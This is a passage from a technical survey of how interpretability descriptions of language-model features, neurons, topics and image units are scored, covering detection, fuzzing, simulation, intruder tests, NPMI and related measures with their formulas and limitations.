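| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens fit the description | 0.69 | $676 |

Correlations of this size help sort thousands of descriptions into better and worse, but they are too weak to establish whether a particular description is right.

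Different scores for the same description can also disagree. One latent was active on words such as "is" in formal sentences, and its description mentioned verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the judge only had to recognise a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it also fits many sentences in which the latent is inactive. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise the addresses but could not tell which parts activated the latent. Paulo and colleagues recommend reporting more than one score, and a large gap between two scores often shows what the description leaves out.

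### Rare features and balanced test sets

Detection and fuzzing usually use about as many inactive excerpts as active ones. Paulo and colleagues tested their design choices on 100 of each per latent, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 50 of each. A balanced sample is an efficient way to compare descriptions, but active excerpts are much rarer in real text.

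Suppose that a judge with a given description accepts 90% of active excerpts and 10% of inactive ones. On a balanced test set it scores 0.90. If the feature fires in 1 of every 10,000 excerpts of ordinary text, a million excerpts include 100 active ones and 999,900 inactive ones. The judge accepts 90 of the active excerpts and 99,990 of the inactive ones, so only about 0.09% of the excerpts it accepts are active.

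In general, if $p$ is the share of excerpts in which the feature is active, $h$ the judge's hit rate and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues put active contexts at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each latent. Switching to ordinary text without changing the measure would not help, because the judge's accuracy would still be 90%, while a judge that never flagged anything would reach 99.99%.

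The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for even half of the flagged excerpts to be active. A test with 100 inactive excerpts cannot measure a rate that low. Even if the judge flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, and then only about 0.3% of the flagged excerpts would be active.

This matters little for judging which of two explainers writes better descriptions, but it matters a great deal to someone who reads "this latent detects threats of violence, score 0.90" and assumes that the latent is active on all, or even most, texts containing such threats.

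Random inactive excerpts also make the test too easy. If a latent fires on "appeal" only in reports of court cases, the description "the word 'appeal'" is too broad, but it would score almost perfectly because hardly any random inactive excerpts contain the word. Paulo and colleagues point out this weakness in their own tests and suggest drawing harder inactive excerpts from latents with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

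### Two kinds of error

A single accuracy figure also combines two errors with different causes. A feature may fire on text outside its description because the description is too narrow or the feature responds to several unrelated things. It may also fail to fire on text that fits, because the description is too broad or the feature is unreliable.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured how often neurons stay silent on text that fits their descriptions and how often they fire on text that doesn't. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions, published by Bills and colleagues, had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. To test for silence, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each one into a sentence. To test for firing on text that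 doesn't fit, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the description. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

Let $E$ be the test sentences that fit the description and $A$ the test sentences that activate the neuron. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

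Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall 0.50. On average, a neuron failed to activate on about a third of the sentences that fitted its description, and about half of the sentences that activated it did not fit. The neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. Even so, the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, against 0.00 when the team paired descriptions with randomly chosen neurons.

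The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a score above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Some of the uncovered firings may therefore be weak ones that the descriptions were never meant to cover. This does not explain the cases where a sentence fits the description but the neuron does not fire.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues explain how such descriptions could get high simulation scores. Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts contain "2000", which the description predicts correctly. The mistake would usually show up only if one of the random excerpts happened to contain "2001". If a share $q$ of all excerpts does,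 the probability is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, the random excerpts would reveal the mistake only 0.5% of the time. Searching for text that fits the description, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues did, reveals the mistake almost immediately.

### Separate scores for separate failures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, built an evaluation that reports such failures separately. Their first measure, clarity, tests whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes new texts from the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on randomly chosen natural text. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text that expresses the concept and $a_n$ the activation on one that does not, the score is

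$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

where $P$ is the share of all such pairs in which $a_c$ is larger. A score of 0 means that the feature does not separate the two groups, and a score of 1 means that it separates them completely.

For responsiveness, they apply the same formula to natural texts only. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the researchers drop the doubtful cases. They use the same ratings for purity, which falls when unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly. To compute it, they lower an activation threshold step by step and average the precision:

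$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At threshold $j$, precision $p_j$ is the share of texts above the threshold that express the concept, and recall $r_j$ is the share of concept texts that lie above it. Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the concept, so firing on unrelated text lowers precision. The same firing lowers recall in Huang, Geiger and colleagues' work, which treats the description as a predictor of the neuron. A fourth measure in *FADE* concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

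Separate measures make some failures easier to diagnose. One feature in the paper responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated the feature contained the word "belt". Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about clothing. Another feature reacted strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered clarity and purity.

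Puri and colleagues also examined published descriptions of features in Llama 3.1 8B. Another team had generated these descriptions with an explainer trained to achieve high simulation scores. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. This would happen if the explainer had learned to raise simulation scores without describing the features more completely.

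*FADE* does not solve the base-rate problem. The formula for $G$ compares pairs, so its value does not depend on how rare the concept is, and a feature can score close to 1 and still fire mostly on unrelated text. Purity does depend on the mix of texts, but only on the mix that the researchers sampled. *FADE*'s ratings come from a language model, GPT-4o mini. Puri and colleagues compared them with those of a larger model, GPT-4o, and found 93% agreement on texts without the concept, 79% on texts that clearly express it and 45% on partial cases. The low agreement on partial cases supports dropping them, but the comparison involves two models from the same company and does not measure agreement with people.

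### Features that stay silent on similar text

If a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its description, either the description or the feature could be at fault. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this ambiguity by testing features without descriptions. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, 10 of them top-activating, and had it write 10 new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. When they added a description to the prompt, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

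Tian and colleagues applied this to a sample of the roughly one million latents in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. A high score therefore did not guarantee that a latent would respond to similar text.

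The true share could be quite different, because the team could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents it sampled. It excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 excerpts and those that often stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened. The excluded group probably included latents that depend on longer passages.

The new texts may also have failed because they did not express the same concept as the originals. Annotators checked this by comparing 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with examples that did activate it. The set also included real activating texts and texts written for other latents, and the annotators did not know which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. So most of the failures were due to the latents rather than the texts, at least as far as a person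 can tell from a short excerpt. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrow latent displaces a broader one. For example, a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a separate algebra latent activates instead.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause in TopK SAEs, which score every latent on each input and keep only the $k$ highest. They measured how often a latent that is active on a text $x$ remains active on a paraphrase $x'$:

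$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P\big(A_i(x') = 1\big)$$

In SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction became more accurate. Many rare latents are only just above the activation cut-off, so a small change in wording can cause other latents to displace them. Latents nearest the cut-off became inactive in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

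Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that width made little difference once they held $k$ fixed. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different kinds of SAE, and the largest in the GPT-2 experiments had only 12,288 latents. In those experiments, "rare" also means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, far more often than 1 in 10,000.

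Paraphrasing is the harsher test, and it is sometimes unfair because, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, some latents may represent the details of wording that a paraphrase changes. For example, a latent for apostrophes should stop firing when a paraphrase turns "let's go" into "we should go". Tian and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the new texts are supposed to preserve whatever the activating examples share, including punctuation.

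### Comparing descriptions with co-activation

All of these methods need language model calls for every feature. In *SFAL*, Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that takes less compute and is based on how features relate to one another. They reason that if two latents often fire together, correct descriptions of them should usually be similar in meaning.

For each latent, they make two ranked lists of neighbours. For the first, an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, finds the latents with the most similar descriptions. For the second, they count how often latents fire together in chunks of 256 tokens and compute the association between latents $i$ and $j$:

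$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{m_{1\bullet}\,m_{0\bullet}\,m_{\bullet 1}\,m_{\bullet 0}}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ counts the chunks where both fire, $m_{00}$ counts those where neither fires, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ count those where only one fires. The denominator contains the row and column totals. SFAL ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the two lists agree, with most weight on the top of each list.

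Mercorio and colleagues asked four experts to rate 100 descriptions for accuracy and completeness against the features' top activations. On latents from Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.56 for fuzzing and between 0.50 and 0.63 for SFAL, depending on the embedding model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.60 for fuzzing and between 0.53 and 0.60 for SFAL. SFAL seems roughly as good as fuzzing at predicting these ratings, and it needed only two hours on one graphics processor. However, the researchers chose the 100 descriptions to cover the full range of SFAL scores, which may have favoured SFAL, since a wide spread in one measure tends to raise its correlation with others.

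A mistaken description can pass this test. Two latents that fire on the same passages give the explainer similar examples, so it may write similar descriptions that are wrong in the same way. The experts might not notice, because they saw only top activations. Correct descriptions can also fail, because some things occur together without meaning similar things, such as the verbs and their objects that Mercorio and colleagues mention.

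### Language models in place of users

A description can be accurate without helping anyone predict what the model will do. Simulatability measures how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. Tests with people are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the people with language models in *Post-hoc Unsupervised Concept-based Explanation for Language*. Their framework is now known as ConSim. They report that these simulators rank explanation methods consistently and are an effective substitute for human assessments.

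In a ConSim experiment, the simulator predicts the output of a text classifier. It first receives the task and an explanation of which learned concepts count for or against each class. These concepts may be SAE latents. The simulator may also see some texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output on new texts, without an explanation of those texts. The score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly.

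This score means little without a control. The researcher has to run the same simulator on the same texts with everything except the explanation, and subtract:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which repeated and extended the ConSim experiments. They selected test texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Yet simulators that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if such a simulator matched every correct prediction, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. This is presumably because the same texts mislead both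 models.

Concept explanations and lists of important words gave small but statistically significant gains, except with one of the four simulators, where the pattern reversed. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In a task that involved dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method summarised a concept that counted against "dentist" as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty". An SAE produced a concept in favour of "dentist" that included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had a mean score of 0.712.

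To stop a simulator from simply solving the task, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this with a deliberately useless explanation whose only concepts were the class names. It linked Class_0 to "surgeon" but contained nothing about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real method. An SAE whose latents reveal the hidden names could benefit in the same way, so the researchers recommend always including such an explanation as a baseline. They also recommend using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, several different simulators, and tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge.

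The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would probably also do the task better without them, so the control would be just as necessary.

### When a judge can replace people

The closest comparison between language model judges and people concerns explanations that a model writes about its own answers, not descriptions of features. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Two language model judges did a similar task.

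Human accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about fifteen more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The judges' accuracy rose much more, by roughly 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker, averaged over explanations from three models. The gains may differ partly because the judges could apparently decline to answer, while the people had to guess. The judges' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A researcher who relied on the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped these participants.

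A gain over the control may also have little to do with the model being explained. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also by Hong and Roth (2026), a judge predicted the answers of several question-answering models. Seeing a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's rate of exact matches with that model's answers by 24 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its rate for other models' answers by 18 points on average, so most of the benefit came from information about the task.

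The equivalent control for feature descriptions is to give the judge another feature's description. When Paulo and colleagues did this, the median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 respectively for the real descriptions. The judge therefore relies on the description in this setting, which makes detection and fuzzing more trustworthy than ConSim without its control. A high score still does not show that the feature reflects anything the model learned, since features from randomly initialised models can also score well.

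A language model can fairly replace a person in matching text to a description if researchers have compared its answers with human ones on similar features. The comparison should include weak activations and near misses as well as top examples, because a model that agrees with people on easy cases may disagree with them on hard ones. Researchers should also report agreement for each kind of feature, since models can be weak on some kinds, such as patterns that depend on neighbouring words.

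A language model judge is a poor substitute for human participants when the claim is that a description helps people. People have less time and different background knowledge, and a persuasive but unhelpful text can do them more harm. In Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4, the explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but hardly improved their predictions, a problem that the judges' accuracy scores did not reveal.

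## Testing coherence without a description

A low score for a description can mean that the feature is incoherent or only that the description is poor. Some features may also be easy to recognise but hard to put into words. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing the feature's examples directly. They mix the examples with one item that doesn't belong and ask a judge to find it. If judges succeed much more often than they would by guessing, the examples share something recognisable.

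### Intruders among words and topics

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced this test for topic models. The researchers took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic but high probability in another, because a word that was rare everywhere would stand out for its rarity alone. A person saw the six words in random order and picked the odd one out. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

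The score for topic $k$, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

Here $S$ is the number of people, $\omega_k$ is the intruder and $i_{k,s}$ is the word that person $s$ picked. Wrong answers can also be informative. One topic from the *New York Times* had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis", although it was not the intruder. Someone naming the topic from the same list would probably have written "politics" and ignored the misfit.

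A second task, topic intrusion, tests whether the model attaches topics to the right documents. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics. Three are the topics with the highest weight in that document, and the fourth is an intruder with a low weight. The score compares the weights of the real intruder and of the topic the person rejected:

$$\text{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \theta_{d,*} - \log \theta_{d,s}\right)$$

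where $\theta_{d,*}$ is the weight of the real intruder in document $d$ and $\theta_{d,s}$ is the weight of the topic that person $s$ chose. The score is 0 if everyone finds the intruder, and it falls as people reject topics to which the model gives more weight. A Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high. The article "Book" scored low because it ranges over history, science and commerce.

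Chang and colleagues used both tasks to compare three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics. At the time, researchers usually judged such models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a trained model gives to the words of documents it has not seen. The correlated topic model had the best likelihood in most cases, but its topics scored worst when people judged them. Models with better likelihood tended to have lower precision on word intrusion. Likelihood measures how well a model predicts words, not whether its topics make sense, so there was no strong reason to expect it to agree with people's judgments.

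The test may also have been harder for the correlated topic model. Chang and colleagues point out that its topics are related to one another, so an intruder from one topic may nearly fit in another. An intruder score therefore depends on the intruder as well as the feature.

### Counting words that occur together

Because human judges cost time and money, researchers looked for an automatic substitute. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high if a topic's top words often occur near one another in a large reference collection. For the top $N$ words of a topic, it is

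$$\text{NPMI} = \sum_{j=2}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{j-1} \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $P(w_i)$ is the share of text windows that contain word $w_i$ and $P(w_i, w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. A window is often ten words long. Suppose that two words each occur in 1% of windows. If they are independent, they share 0.01% of windows and the pair contributes 0. If they share 0.5%, the pair contributes $\log 50 / \log 200 \approx 0.74$, and if they always occur together, it contributes 1. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives an average that does not depend on $N$.

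Early studies found that NPMI correlated with human judgements of classical topic models, and developers of new models largely stopped asking people to judge them. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed better coherence, and found that none included a systematic human evaluation.

They then compared one classical model with two neural ones, using at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. One neural model clearly scored highest on NPMI, and the classical model was clearly second. Human judgments didn't match this ranking and varied by task. That neural model did better on word intrusion, but the classical one did better when people rated how related the words were. The rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the reference collection.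 Even with the best automatic measure they tested, about one in five of the significant differences between sets of topics did not appear in the human scores.

This is partly because NPMI gives higher scores to obscure topics, whose rare technical terms often occur together but are unfamiliar to many people. Crowdworkers said they knew the words over 90% of the time for the classical model, but only 70% of the time for the neural model that scored best on NPMI. NPMI can also underrate topics that people find coherent. A topic with words such as "medicaid", "hospitals" and "uninsured" had an NPMI of only 0.13, although 96% of people found the intruder.

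A meaningful topic can also fail a human intruder test. One topic from the *New York Times* contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed", "broker" and "weeks". These words are typical of property listings, but only 23% of people found the intruder, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. Someone who knows the newspaper might recognise the topic at once. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against a feature if the judges do not know the kind of data it comes from.

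### Newer tests for topics

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and recruited annotators who did know the subject, philosophy students. They measured coherence automatically with $C_V$, a relative of NPMI. Of the six, Top2Vec had the highest $C_V$ but the lowest accuracy on word intrusion (69%), while BERTopic had the highest accuracy (90%) and the second-lowest $C_V$. The confidence intervals for individual models were wide, but the disagreement between the two measures at the extremes suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary is not the only problem with automatic coherence.

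Prouteau and colleagues also measured how similar each intruder was in meaning to the topic's own words. More similar intruders were harder to find, though the correlation was weak ($r = -0.145$). Adjusting for similarity did not change the ranking of the model families, but they recommend controlling it when building the test.

Prouteau and colleagues added a task called Topic Word Mixing to detect coherent topics that are nearly the same, which word intrusion can't do. A person sees eight words and says whether they come from one topic or two. When there are two, they are similar topics. Annotators agreed much less on this task than on word intrusion (chance-corrected agreement of 0.27 versus 0.69), so individual answers are less reliable.

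Other proposals replace the annotators with a language model. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) gives a chatbot a topic's words, asks it for a one-word topic name and has it list any intruders. If the chatbot lists $|I_i|$ intruders among the $m$ words of topic $i$, the score over $n$ topics is

$$\text{CTC}_{\text{Intrusion}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{|I_i|}{m}\right)$$

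Unlike Chang and colleagues' test, this procedure has no planted intruder, so there is no correct answer. A chatbot that never flagged a word would give every topic a perfect score.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) criticises intrusion tests for covering only a topic's top words. In its procedure, a person reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic, writes a label for the category, and then judges how well seven other documents fit it. A topic scores well if these judgements agree with the model's weights for the documents. Because people write the label themselves instead of being given one, the procedure also tests whether the topic suggests a category that they can apply to new documents.

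NPMI had almost no correlation with the resulting ranking of topics (between −0.18 and 0.01). Language models following the same procedure did better. Excluding the two smallest models, their correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.19 to 0.51, compared with 0.09 to 0.41 for one human annotator against the others. A good language model therefore seems about as useful here as one more annotator, but a single annotator does not reliably predict how other people would rank topics.

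### Intruders among texts

Paulo and Belrose (2026) adapted the intruder test to SAE latents in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that do not, without having to explain the difference.

Each question contains five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and marks show the tokens on which it fires. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other latent but not this one. It has about as many marks as the other excerpts, placed on random tokens, so that the judge cannot identify it by its lack of marks. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

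The four activating excerpts all come from the same decile of the latent's activations, and the latent's score is its average accuracy over the ten deciles. This prevents a latent from scoring well on its strongest examples alone. If judges were always right in the top decile and guessed in the other nine, the score would be 28%.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and tested 105 latents. People averaged 64% overall and 78% in the top deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. These results are encouraging for weak activations.

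However, the human judges were the paper's authors, and they could remember earlier questions about the same latent, though they mixed the order of the questions to reduce this effect. Two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 in a smaller comparison on 40 latents, but each latent had only three to five questions. The experiment shows that experts can often find the intruder, but it leaves open whether other people can.

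Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, with 50 questions per latent. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the authors' own, so it ranked the latents in much the same order, although it usually found fewer intruders. The choice of judge matters a great deal, because Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time, and anyone relying on it would have concluded that most of these latents were incoherent.

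An artefact could still pass this test because the intruder comes from another latent's examples and will often be about a different subject. If a latent fires on arbitrary words in legal contracts, a judge can pick out an excerpt about football as the intruder without looking at the marks. The marks can also reveal the intruder when a latent fires on several adjacent tokens, because the intruder's randomly placed marks will look scattered. Harder intruders, such as another contract passage with marks on adjacent tokens, would help with both problems.

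Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent only registered whether one concept was present, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four excerpts came from the top decile and the fifth from the bottom. With the deciles reversed, accuracy fell to about 13%, perhaps because the strong example looks typical and one of the weak ones looks odd. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents cannot be on-off detectors of a single concept.

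### How many incoherent latents pass by luck

In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, people answered only 10 to 20 questions on an average latent. With so few questions, some incoherent latents will get a respectable score by luck. A judge who guesses on ten questions with five options each gets at least five right with probability

$$P(X \geq 5) = \sum_{x=5}^{10}\binom{10}{x}(0.2)^x(0.8)^{10-x} \approx 0.033$$

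Out of 1,000 incoherent latents, about 33 would therefore score 50% or more by chance. A researcher who tested them all and published only the best would report about 33 false positives.

Asking more questions quickly reduces the number of chance successes. With 20 questions, about 3 of the 1,000 would reach 50%, and with 50 questions the probability of any one doing so is roughly two in a million. Retesting the 33 successes on ten new questions would also work, since only about one would pass again. The new questions need new excerpts so that the judge cannot rely on remembered answers.

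Luck doesn't explain the overall result for the 105 latents. A third of them scored above 80%, and the probability of getting at least eight out of ten by guessing is less than one in 10,000. But ten answers are too few to measure accuracy precisely for a single latent. Five correct answers out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy anywhere between 19% and 81%, so a latent with this result could be incoherent or quite clear.

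### Replacing the judge with an embedding model

Asking a large language model 50 questions about each of a million latents is expensive, so Paulo and Belrose proposed a second score based on an embedding model. If a latent is coherent, the embeddings of the texts that activate it should be closer to one another than to the embeddings of other texts.

For each latent, they take a set $E^+$ of activating texts from one decile and a set $E^-$ of texts that don't activate it. They then take one further text of each kind, $q^+$ and $q^-$, and calculate how much closer each is to its own group:

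$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+}\cos(q^+, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-}\cos(q^+, e)\right)$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^-}\cos(q^-, e) - \sum_{e \in E^+}\cos(q^-, e)\right)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The AUROC, calculated from many such comparisons, measures how well the similarities separate activating from non-activating texts. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

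Ordinary embedding models did poorly at this task. In an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores and suspected that the embedding model had not learned what the marks around active tokens meant. For the 2026 version, they trained a different embedding model on texts from about 300 latents of another network. The table gives each method's correlation with the human scores.

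| Method | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Embedding score, after training | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder test with a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Embedding score, before training | 0.42 |

On these latents, the two methods without descriptions matched the human ranking no better than fuzzing, which tests whether marked tokens fit a written description. Leaving out the description does make a low score easier to interpret. The trained embedding model's result needs some caution, because Paulo and Belrose trained it only on latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. It may have learned to recognise the kinds of latent that score well on those methods.

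### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) developed a similar test with two options for image models in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees images that activate a unit very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then picks which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Guessing is correct 50% of the time, which leaves less room to separate good units from bad ones than a test with five options.

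This was a formal user study, with 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. In the first experiment, participants were right 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs, 82% after seeing synthetic feature visualisations, and close to chance when they saw no reference images. Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who did not, and units researchers had picked for their clarity were only slightly easier than random ones. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

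Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how much the images could help at best, so they took one new photograph from those that activate the unit most and one from those that activate it least. A unit can therefore get a high score even if nobody could predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task to compare nine image models. Units were no easier to understand in larger models or in models trained on more data, and they seemed harder to understand in the newest models than in older ones. The study covered 767 units with about 30 participants per unit and cost at least $12,000.

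Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the same task. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to match human judgements. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. For the strongly activating photograph $q^+$ and the weakly activating one $q^-$, they calculate

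$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

where $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating reference images. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to human scores for 5% of the units. If the two photographs resemble the reference images equally, $p$ is 0.5. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

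For individual units, the correlation with the human scores was 0.80. Each human score came from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect measure would have reached about 0.82. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then made predictions about units that nobody had tested. They selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random units. This is better validation than the SAE intruder test has so far, because the predictions came before the human data and the participants were not the authors.

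The automatic score made it possible to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. But the human data validate the score only for this task, so the score, like the task, measures how recognisable a unit's extremes are.

### What a coherent feature may lack

Judges in all these tests look only at inputs, not at what the network does next, so a feature can pass even if the network never uses it. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that units with easily understood features play a less important role in a network. If that is right, a researcher who keeps only the features with the highest intruder scores could discard much of what the network relies on.

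The examples can also be coherent because of the data alone. An English intruder among four Arabic texts is easy to spot, whether or not the language model has learned anything about Arabic. The top sentences for random directions in BERT would probably often pass an intruder test too, because a sentence from elsewhere in the collection would look out of place among them.

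## Matching features to labelled concepts

An intruder test can show that a feature's examples have something in common, but not what it is. If people have already labelled the data, researchers can find out without recruiting anyone, by comparing the inputs that activate the feature with the inputs that carry each label. They then name the feature after the label that fits best. The annotators take the place of study participants. They usually labelled the data before anyone had seen the feature, so it could not have influenced their labels. However, the method can only find concepts that somebody chose to label, and when researchers compare thousands of features with hundreds of labels, some pairs will match by chance.

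### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They merged several datasets into one, Broden, whose labels cover more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. A unit in these networks produces an activation map, a coarse grid that shows how strongly it responds at each position in the image. The procedure has four steps:

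1. Run the network on every image and find the threshold that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and keep the region $M_k$ where the activation reaches the threshold.
3. Compare $M_k$ with the region $L_c$ that carries the label $c$, adding up pixels over the whole dataset:

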